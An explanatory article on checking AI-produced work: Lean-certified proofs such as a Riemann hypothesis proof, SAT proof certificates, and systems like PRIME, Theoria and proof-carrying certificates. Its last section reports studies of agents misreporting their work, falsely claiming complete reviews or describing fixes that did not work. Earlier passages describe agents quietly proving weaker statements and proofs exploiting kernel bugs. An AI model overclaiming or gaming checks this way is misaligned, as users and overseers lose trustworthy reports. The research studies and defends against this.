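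In an earlier test, Necula and Peter Lee attached such proofs to small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter could then run without safety checks. The proofs covered only the safety policy, so a filter that stayed within its memory could still let the wrong traffic through.

### The small program that has to be right

A proof assistant checks mathematical proofs in general. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took about 20 years of human work, but AI can now write such proofs in days.

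Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, separates writing a proof from checking it. A large and complicated part of the software translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal logical language, filling in routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the translation. If the model made a mistake in the proof, or the software filled in a step wrongly, the kernel rejects the result. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable, therefore includes the kernel but not the model.

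This works just as well for a proof written by many agents. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how the company Axiom Math had agents translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The agents worked in parallel and found many of their own tasks. A reader can know that the theorems follow from the definitions without finding out which agent wrote which line or what it tried first.

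### Solvers that share and delete their work

Some programs that solve logical problems also divide their work among many workers and delete much of it. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, where "no solution" can mean that no input triggers a certain fault. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) points out that a solution is its own certificate, because anyone can substitute it into the clauses. Checking an answer of "no solution" requires a proof.

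A solver makes progress by deriving new clauses from old ones. The proof lists derived clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example that starts from four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Line 5 of the proof adds the clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". To verify it, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Line 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false, so the four clauses have no solution.

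The hints are part of a format called LRAT, introduced in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016). An older format, DRAT, omits them, so the checker has to search for the relevant clauses. The 2016 paper notes that this search can take a lot of computation. With hints, the checker never has to search, and it can be simple enough for someone to prove it correct.

Solvers derive huge numbers of clauses and delete most of them to save memory. The proof file keeps the line that derived each deleted clause and adds a deletion line, which lets the checker drop the clause too. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) explains that deletion is safe because removing a clause removes a constraint, which cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Deleting a clause too early may make a later step fail, so that the checker rejects a valid proof,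 but it cannot make the checker accept an invalid one.

"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" shows that however the positive whole numbers are split into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and the team also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. Checking a certificate is usually easier than repeating the search, but certificates are not always short. Cryptographic proofs, however, can be much shorter than the computation they cover.

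When many solvers work on one problem, they send one another the clauses that seem most useful. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) describes Mallob, a system that prioritizes the shortest clauses and strictly limits how much the solvers send. A clause arrives without the steps that led to it, much as a subagent's finding reaches the lead agent without the work behind it.

Suppose one solver derives line 5 above, sends it to a second solver and deletes it, and the second solver uses it to derive line 6. Neither solver's log is a complete proof, because the first log never reaches the empty clause and the second relies on a clause whose derivation it doesn't contain.

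Michaelson, Schreiber and colleagues solved this problem in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers* (2023) by combining the solvers' logs into one proof. Each solver logs every clause it derives with a number unique across all solvers and the numbers of the clauses it relied on. After the run, a program starts at the empty clause and works backwards through all the logs. It keeps only the lines that the conclusion depends on and orders them so that every clause comes after its sources. The combined proof also needs new deletion lines, because one solver may have deleted a clause that another still needed. A clause can be deleted after the last line that uses it, which is easy to find when reading backwards.

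The team ran this on 100 machines with 16 processor cores each and found the extra time reasonable. But although 1,600 cores shared the solving, a single checker had to read the whole finished proof. Schreiber's *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-the-Fly LRAT Checking* (2024) avoids a single proof file by running a small checker alongside each solver to verify every derivation as it happens. When a solver sends a clause to others, its checker adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving solver's checker verifies the signature and accepts the clause without its derivation. On up to 2,432 cores, checking lengthened the median run by at most 42%, and the overhead was about a tenth of the earlier approach's.

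The faster method leaves no proof, so nobody can recheck the result later. A user has to trust that the right checkers ran and that the signing key stayed secret. An operator who expects a dispute would do better to produce the complete proof.

Teams of agents could borrow much of this. Each agent would number the claims it derives and log them with their sources before compaction, and a program would work backwards from the conclusion to assemble the final justification. Pruning is riskier for agents, however, because the omitted material could weaken the conclusion, which cannot happen with the clauses left out of a SAT proof. For example, working backwards from "The business has become more profitable" would leave out the note about the 12.6, because the conclusion never relied on it.

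### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library, Mathlib, and the wider Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

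They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented one set of checks in detail. These checks and those by other volunteers covered the following points.

Lean has to be able to compile the files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records no errors in any of the 175,187 files, and dozens of other people also compiled them successfully. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Successful compilation does not show which theorem the files prove, or that they contain no tricks.

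Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about the zeta function, ζ(s), where s is a complex number. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because ζ has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. Alpöge did not write this definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it the year before, and experts had examined it. Volunteers put the statement into a file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib behind the proof was identical to the official one, so nobody had changed the definition of ζ.

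Anyone can write a Lean file that declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proves" it in one line, but Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. Here the list contained only the three standard ones, which cover when two statements count as equal, when equivalent objects count as equal, and choosing an element from any nonempty collection. If the author had filled a gap with a placeholder, it would have appeared in the same list.

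**Independent kernels.** Lean's kernel could have a bug, so volunteers also ran checkers that other people had written. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. A third checker, lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean and proved partly correct, accepted every file, although five needed a higher step limit. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have been formally verified, so neither can accept an invalid proof if set theory is sound. Older versions of both stopped without a verdict because they did not support one construction that Alpöge used. Sutherland correctly recorded this as "declined" rather than as a rejection.

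Lean source files can run code while they compile, and hostile code could interfere with a checker. Volunteers therefore exported the finished proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, which cannot run code, and gave that to the checkers. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced an identical file.

These precautions were justified. Several bugs from the summer of 2026 weaken the argument in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that on July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could also defeat comparator, the recommended tool for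 checking proofs that might be dishonest. The nanoda checker did not have that bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

In August, the developers fixed another fault that had let a false proof past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, according to the notes for the next version of Lean (2026). OpenAI's internal models had helped to find bugs in the kernel, and could presumably help somebody exploit them too. The Riemann proof used the version with these fixes. Several kernels are still better than one, but they can share mistakes, as can the reviewing models discussed earlier. The checkers with their own proofs of correctness give assurance that adding more kernels does not.

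The certificate gave mathematicians good reason to accept the theorem but did not explain why it is true. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Soon afterwards, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, using some new arguments, and several independent checkers accepted that version too. Either proof establishes the theorem, regardless of how Alpöge and Claude found the original.

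### Stopping an agent from proving something easier

Alpöge's proof had to match a statement that other people had written. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof could succeed by proving something weaker without reporting the change. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this when proving safety and stability properties of moving systems, such as robots.

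One of their examples has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). An agent proposes a steering rule and the function

W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, zero on the circle and negative outside. A fixed theorem turns this proposal into four statements that need proof:

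1. The steering stays within its permitted limits.
2. W is not negative anywhere the system can start. (It is at least 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 there.)
3. W is negative throughout the forbidden disc. (The disc's nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin, so W is at most −2.34.)
4. Whenever the system is on the circle, its movement makes W increase.

If all four hold, the system can never leave the circle, so it never reaches the disc.

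Automatic solvers proved the first three statements but could not settle the last one within 30 seconds. The system then asked an agent for a Lean proof. The definitions, assumptions and statement were locked, so the agent could write only the body of the proof. Its first two attempts failed because of a missing name and a mismatched argument. Its third showed that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. A separate audit rejects any proof that contains placeholders or extra axioms. Once the proof has passed, nobody needs the failed attempts or the agent's reasons for choosing W to check the result.

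Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 such tasks (77%), compared with 60% when a model had a single attempt and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, the solvers could not complete the verification without Lean. The systems in the other 24 tasks may still be safe, because the search may have missed a suitable function.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for the Riemann hypothesis. LLM2Cert relies on a solver's verdict that no counterexample exists, so a bug in the solver could cause it to certify a false statement. The theorem is also about equations that a real robot may not follow exactly.

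### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Locking a statement does not help if the statement is already wrong. Xena gives a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. It would be worse if somebody accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the "theorem" would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

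Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a formal statement is right. Axiom Math also produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is sensible, since most mistakes in the definitions would probably make the classification false, but it is an inference that the kernel did not check.

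Readers can also mistake a proof of one claim for a proof of a bigger one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For around 38 of these results, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a summary that called the paper "checked in Lean" would wrongly suggest that the main theorem had been checked.

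Sometimes people disagree about which statement should have been proved. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, passed Lean's checks in September. Mathematicians accept its logic but dispute whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

Software has the same problem. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a report of a test of a file-compression library that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The testers found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One allowed an attack that no specification ruled out, and the other was in the underlying C++ software, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

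Most conclusions in a research report have no formal statement at all. The investor could try to supply one by defining "more profitable" as a higher operating margin after one-off gains. If g is the total of such gains in this year's profit, and last year had none, the claim becomes

(63 − g) / 420 > 48 / 400

which is true exactly when g is less than 12.6, the size of the gain that the subagent suspected. A proof assistant could certify this equivalence, but no proof can establish how much of the 63 was a one-off gain, or whether this definition captures what the investor means by profitable. Somebody has to read the accounts and make a case for an answer.

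## Checking reasoning that cannot be fully formalized

The argument for an answer is usually a few paragraphs of prose, in which it is easy to skip a step. "The margin rose, so the business has become more profitable" reads smoothly but leaves out the assumption that nothing unusual affected this year's profit. Several researchers have tried to expose such gaps by making agents list their premises, their steps, and what justifies each step, so that someone can check each part separately. The parts are still in ordinary language, so a program can check only some of them. For instance, it can confirm that every premise has a source, but a model or a person usually has to judge whether the source supports the premise.

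### Deciding beforehand what would be enough

One way to limit that judgment is to write down, before anyone looks at the evidence, which findings would justify each conclusion. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, give the example of a company that receives reports of software flaws. It accepts a report for investigation if the report has a description (D) and either a severity rating (S) with an advisory that a curator has reviewed (R), or a link to a published advisory (L). The company would therefore accept either of two combinations, which Khosravi and Huo call evidence routes:

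{D, S, R} or {D, L}

These resemble de Kleer's support sets, except that they exist before the evidence does. Suppose an agent finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory. It could accept the report anyway, which would be unjustified. It could also settle for a weaker conclusion, such as "the report has a description", without looking for a link that would have been enough. PRIME addresses both mistakes:

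1. The system stores the routes, along with a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them.
2. The agent chooses which checks to run, and a separate program records each result.
3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the program looks for a completed route. If there is none, it refuses.
4. The program also tells the agent which unfinished route could still lead to the strongest conclusion. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

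In the example, the missing review rules out the first route, so the program directs the agent to look for the link.

The agent cannot get an unjustified conclusion past this program, whatever it does. Assuming that the program and the template that words the answer both work, Khosravi and Huo show that

P(wrong conclusion) ≤ P(wrong routes) + P(wrong check result)

so a reviewer has two places to look for errors.

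The researchers tested PRIME on 480 tasks they built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The main model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. When it could see the routes and its own results but nothing enforced them, it reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks. In 67 cases, its own record contained a failed check on every route. An agent that saw neither the routes nor the record reported unjustified conclusions on 13.0% of the tasks, but it reported a conclusion on only 59% of the tasks that supported one, compared with 99% for the model that could see both.

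With PRIME the rate was zero. Khosravi and Huo point out that this was guaranteed, because the routes were also the answer key and every check returned the correct value. The experiment is more informative about how enforcement affects the score. The agents scored points for justified conclusions, with more for stronger ones, and the evidence allowed an average of at most 59.2 out of 100. The unrestricted agent scored 38.0. Refusing unjustified conclusions lowered this to 30.1, because the agent often stopped before it had completed a better route. Telling it what to check next raised the score to 45.5, and running the remaining checks automatically raised it to 59.2. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that a fixed script can also do this job when the location of each piece of evidence is known.

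For the margin report, the investor could require someone to search the notes to both years' accounts for one-off items, remove any they find, and recalculate. This rule would have blocked the report, but the investor has to think of one-off gains beforehand. The method is therefore better suited to questions an organization asks repeatedly than to open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which conclusions the agents will propose.

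### Giving every step a licence

For an open-ended question, a system can instead check the argument once the agent has produced it. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have a model rewrite a finished answer as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Every step to a new state names one of three licences: a fact given in the problem, a computation, or a citation of a rule, definition or theorem. A second model, told to look for errors, compares the states before and after. If Δ is the set of changes between them and L is the set of changes that the licence permits, the step is acceptable only if

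Δ ⊆ L

A true statement that the licence does not cover still fails. The margin argument might look like this:

| Step | Change | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Goal: has the business become more profitable? | None needed |
| 1 | Add profits of 48 and 63, and revenues of 400 and 420 | Given in the accounts |
| 2 | Add margins of 12% and 15% | Computation |
| 3 | Replace the goal with "Yes" | Rule: a business has become more profitable if its margin without one-off items has risen |

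The judging model should reject step 3. The rule applies to margins without one-off items, and no earlier step has established that the 63 contains none. To repair the argument, the agent would have to add that premise as a separate step, with a licence. It may not find a licence, but a reader would at least see what the conclusion assumes.

If the judges reject a step, another model can overrule them when all their objections are trivial. The system can also add a standard convention as an explicit assumption, or send the argument back for a limited number of repairs. It then certifies the answer or declines it.

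Saldivar and Slivinski tried this on 185 difficult expert questions. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key, compared with 83.8% of all the answers before any checking. A much simpler method did equally well: two other models each rated each answer as a whole, and 92.4% and 93.3% of their 105 top-rated answers were correct. A refusal was weak evidence of a mistake, since 58 of the 80 answers that Theoria declined to certify were correct.

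The step-by-step format has a clearer advantage with hidden premises. In a second test, Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 model-generated arguments, each with one planted error. The step-by-step judges found 29 of the 32 hidden premises and all 20 fabricated citations, while the same model reading each argument as a whole found 20 of the premises and 18 of the citations. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern, because a judge can see a wrong number in any format but can see an unstated assumption only when every change must be justified.

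The two kinds of judge also tend to make different mistakes on the expert questions. Requiring approval from both Theoria and one of the whole-answer judges raised accuracy to 95–96%, but only 42–46% of the answers passed.

A program can decide whether a step is valid if the steps are simple enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, require a model to write each step as two premises, a named rule and a conclusion. A logic engine works out every conclusion that the premises allow and compares these with the model's. The logic can handle uncertain statements. If w₊ is the amount of evidence for a statement and w₋ the amount against it, the statement has a frequency f and a confidence c:

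f = w₊ / (w₊ + w₋)

c = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊ + w₋ + 1)

Three observations for a statement and one against it give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Each conclusion also lists the ID numbers of the original statements it was derived from. The logic's rules don't allow combining two claims that share any of these statements, so the same evidence isn't counted twice.

A step can follow a named rule without being proven. For example, this logic can derive "birds are flying animals" by induction from "robins are birds" and "robins are flying animals", but with reduced confidence. A reader therefore has to check which rule a step uses as well as whether the engine accepted it.

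The method is far from practical use. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 artificial two-step problems, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In many settings, fewer than 20% of the answers passed even a fairly lenient standard. The problems contained only statements that one thing is a kind of another or equivalent to it, and few sentences in a market survey have that form.

### A template for reviewing code

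Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give the agent a fixed outline for its argument and let it supply the content. Their agents had to judge, without running the code, whether two proposed changes to a program would pass and fail the same tests. The agent filled in a template by stating what each change does, tracing each relevant test under both changes, and giving either a counterexample or a reason none exists. Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, although no checker accepts or rejects it.

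One pair of changes came from Django, a framework for building websites. Both were meant to print a year as two digits. For the year 476, the first used a function called `format` to produce "0476" and kept the last two digits. The second divided 476 by 100 and kept the remainder. An agent reasoning in the ordinary way concluded that both print "76". With the template, the agent looked up `format` and found that the same file defined its own `format` function, which Python would use instead of the standard one. That function worked only on dates and would stop with an error when given the number 476, so the two changes were not equivalent.

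Ugare and Chandra tried the template with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs they had chosen to be difficult. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent needed 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from pairs that were equivalent, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs that behaved differently, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the agent still approved about one in six of them, which is the more serious mistake for a reviewer.

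This template seems to work mainly as a checklist that makes the agent look in more places. Ugare and Chandra write that with it an agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but nothing enforces that, and their error analysis includes agents that assumed what a function did without tracing it.

### Weighing evidence on both sides

An argument can also go wrong because its sources disagree. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that looks for evidence against each claim as well as for it. Models split an answer into claims and score how strongly each passage supports or contradicts them, while the proof assistant Lean checks what the system does with those scores. Koomullil calls the line between what models judge and what a program can verify the trust boundary.

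Koomullil enters each kind of model judgment into Lean as a named assumption, such as "the support scores are correct". These assumptions appear when Lean lists the axioms that a certificate depends on. An investor can see which judgments the result relies on, but still needs other evidence that the models make those judgments well.

For each claim and passage, a model gives three scores that add up to 1: how far the passage supports the claim, how far it contradicts it, and how far it does neither. The system takes the highest support score, β⁺, and the highest contradiction score, β⁻, across all passages. It compares each with a threshold and gives the claim one of four statuses:

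| | β⁻ below its threshold | β⁻ at or above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **β⁺ at or above its threshold** | Supported | Contested |
| **β⁺ below its threshold** | Unknown | Contradicted |

Suppose the claim is "The business has become more profitable", both thresholds are 0.5, and a model gives these scores:

| Passage | Supports | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income statements for both years | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
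| Footnote: warehouse sold at a gain of 12.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Then β⁺ is 0.80 and β⁻ is 0.75, so the claim is contested. A check that measured only support would have passed it with a score of 0.80. But the check can detect a conflict only among the passages it receives. If the agents had never retrieved the footnote, β⁻ would have been 0.05 and the claim would have counted as supported.

The system gives each claim a weight. It releases the whole answer if supported claims make up a large enough share of the total weight and if contradicted and contested claims together stay below a limit. Lean confirms that the statuses follow from the scores, that the shares are correct, and that the decision follows the rule.

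If the answer fails, the system can release the largest certifiable part of it, which is the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule. Koomullil illustrates this with an invented medical answer, using thresholds of 0.7 for support and 0.5 for contradiction:

| Claim | Weight | β⁺ | β⁻ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
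| How often to take it | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
| No relevant allergy | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

The system removes the last two claims. It also removes the drug, because a separate rule allows the recommendation only if the allergy claim is supported. The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain, with a weight of 4 out of 8.

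This answer is safer than the original but odd, because it includes how often to take a drug without the drug's name. Nobody had written a rule connecting those two claims. Koomullil's proofs assume that any part of an acceptable answer is also acceptable, which is false when one claim qualifies another. If the margin report had included the sentence "this year's profit may include a one-off gain", and the model had found no passage to support it, the system would have marked the sentence as unknown and removed it, but could have kept the claim it qualified. The system keeps a list of what it removes, and readers should receive that list with the answer.

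### The HotpotQA pilot

Koomullil tested the four-way check on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, and GPT-5 scored how well the passages supported each claim. Koomullil altered one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it, and kept the 264 that at least two of three models judged to be contradicted by the evidence. Koomullil left another 203 answers unaltered. The table shows how many answers in each group each of three methods blocked.

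| Method | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way check, at least 50% of weight supported | 100% | 6.4% |
| Four-way check, at least 90% of weight supported | 100% | 22.7% |
| Check for contradictions only | 97.7% | 4.4% |

The 6.4% figure depends on the lenient 50% requirement. The 90% requirement, which Koomullil had registered before the final run, wrongly blocked more than three times as many answers. Koomullil had also rewritten three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. The simple check for contradictions did nearly as well as the four-way check, which caught six more altered answers but wrongly blocked four more unaltered ones.

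The test was also easier than the perfect detection rate suggests, because GPT-5 was on the panel that selected the altered answers. This left out many of the contradictions that GPT-5 was most likely to miss. The alterations were direct reversals or substitutions, so the pilot did not measure whether models notice conflicts that depend on background knowledge. For example, a reader would see that a warehouse sale contradicts a claim about profitability only if they knew why one-off gains matter.

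The system wrongly blocked 6.4% of the unaltered answers when GPT-5 scored all the passages together, but 35.0% when it scored each passage separately, as in Koomullil's formal definition. Two passages may together fully support an answer that combines facts from both, even though neither does alone. However, a single score for all the passages does not show which passage supports the claim.

### Answering, verifying, escalating or refusing

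A failed check does not have to end in a refusal. *Proof-Carrying Generation for Multi-Agent Systems*, the demonstration page of a system called PCG-MAS, describes four possible responses. The system splits an answer into claims and accepts a claim only if it passes five checks:

- **Integrity:** the cited evidence has not changed.
- **Replay:** running the step that produced the support again yields an answer.
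- **Drift:** the repeated answer means the same as the original.
- **Entailment:** the evidence implies the claim and does not contradict it.
- **Coverage:** the evidence addresses what the claim states and not just the same topic.

A program can do the first check by comparing digital fingerprints. The other checks depend at least partly on models. The system then combines their results and the models' confidence into r, the estimated risk of accepting a wrong answer. It answers if r is below 0.20, runs a second verification from 0.20 up to 0.55, passes the case to a stronger verifier or a person from 0.55 up to 0.85, and refuses at 0.85 or above.

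Thresholds like these come from comparing expected costs. Suppose an answer has probability r of being wrong, a wrong answer costs $100, and a second verification costs $10 and catches half of all errors. The expected cost is 100r dollars for answering immediately and 10 + 50r dollars for verifying first, so verification is worthwhile when r is above 0.2. If a wrong answer cost $1,000, the threshold would be 0.02. Operators should therefore set thresholds for each use rather than copy them from a demonstration.

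The estimate of r also has to be accurate. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove its confidence scores accurate without outside cases whose correct answers are known. To check whether 0.2 means one wrong answer in five, an operator needs a set of such cases that resembles the system's actual work.

PCG-MAS can also show which sources a claim depends on by hiding them one at a time and repeating the checks. This can mislead when a claim has alternative support. If either {A, B} or {A, D} is enough to support a claim, hiding only B or only D leaves it supported, so both would look unnecessary even though the claim needs one of them.

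The page describes a simplified demonstration and gives no test results. The test results for the other methods come from their developers. The table summarizes how the methods divide the work.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Checked by a program | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Routes to each conclusion | Whether recorded results complete a route | Whether the routes are right, and any check that involves interpreting text |
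| Theoria | Three kinds of licence | Whether every step has passed | Whether each licence covers its step |
| PCRLLM | Rules of inference | Whether each conclusion follows from its premises | Whether the premises match the text |
| Code-review template | Outline of the argument | Nothing | Everything the agent writes |
| Koomullil's certificates | Statuses, thresholds and rules for release | Whether statuses, shares and the decision follow from the scores | Splitting the answer and scoring support |
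| PCG-MAS | Five checks and four responses | Whether evidence has changed, and which response fits the risk | Support, coverage and sameness of meaning |

### How wrong conclusions still get through

Koomullil's certificates and PCG-MAS both start by having a model split the answer into claims. If the model leaves out "The business has become more profitable" and keeps only "The reported margin rose from 12% to 15%", every remaining claim passes. Koomullil proposes putting the claims back together and comparing the result with the original answer, but a model still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. In the pilot, replacing the model that did the splitting changed the detection rate by less than five points. This suggests the choice of model made little difference for answers of one to three sentences. A long report with qualifications spread over several pages would be a harder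 test.

The number of claims an answer is split into also affects whether it passes. If an answer has ten equally weighted claims and one is contradicted, that claim has 10% of the weight, and the pilot's 5% limit blocks the answer. If the model splits each of the nine supported claims into three, the contradicted claim becomes one of 28, its share falls to 3.6%, and the same answer passes. An operator can prevent this by blocking any answer in which an important claim is contradicted, whatever its share.

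Judging whether a text supports a claim is harder to make safe. In 240 tasks, Khosravi and Huo replaced some of PRIME's exact lookups with a model's reading of a text. PRIME then reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of the tasks, compared with 4.2% for an agent with no enforcement. Once a wrong judgment was in the record, the program treated it like any other result. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced the rate to 0.8%, and the score for justified conclusions fell only from 57.5 to 55.1. An operator who uses PRIME with documents should therefore plan for a second judgment.

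Incomplete rules can do more damage when a program applies them thoroughly. Khosravi and Huo had a model write routes from a US regulation on when clinical trials must report their results. They compared PRIME's conclusions on 600 registered trials with an independent tracker's. When PRIME ran all the remaining checks, 3.2% of its conclusions were stronger than the tracker's. An agent that saw the same routes but was not made to follow them had none, mostly because it stopped at weaker conclusions. It also scored much lower for justified conclusions (31.2 against 47.7). In a larger run on 1,999 trials, 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved a certificate that can extend the deadline, an exception the generated routes had left out. A person who knows the regulation could have noticed the omission by reading the routes before the first case, which is a good reason to keep them short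 and readable.

A valid argument can also start from a false premise. PCRLLM cannot trace a premise to the sentence it came from, so a model could invent one and reason from it correctly. Theoria checks its starting state against the problem, but Saldivar and Slivinski warn that it may miss a subtle misreading, such as "at least" where the problem has "at most". A word can change meaning over several steps that each look fine. In the margin argument, "profit" could mean the reported figure in one step and recurring earnings in another. Koomullil's check compares claims with documents, so a false claim counts as supported even if its only source is a content farm. A reviewer has to assess the sources separately.

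Finally, a model can write a tidy argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. Theoria does this by design, since it rewrites another model's answer. That is harmless for a mathematical proof, but in an investigation, a writer who already knows the conclusion can select only the evidence that supports it. Every step may then have a licence even though the agents found good reasons to doubt the conclusion.

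Ugare and Chandra's template for questions about code includes a partial remedy. The agent has to state what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true, and record what it searched for and found. This didn't prevent a mistake when the agent was asked whether a program needed its check for a missing folder. The agent traced five functions, found a situation in which the check seemed necessary, and answered yes. The answer was well organized and cited specific lines of code, but it was wrong because the agent had missed later code that already handled that situation.

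In the margin report, a template of this kind would include a field for whether the agent had looked for one-off items. In PRIME, a separate program records such lookups. If the agent fills in the template itself, the reader needs a record of its tool calls to know whether the lookup took place.

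## Checking what another agent says it did

Without a record of an agent's tool calls, a reader has to rely on the agent's own account, and agents often report work they have not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fitted into the models' context windows, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either falsely claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap, although nobody had given it a reason to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had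 covered every file. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to use subagents raised coverage, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real software projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when needed. The agent had made the edit, but the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run, so the user restarted the program and got the same errors.

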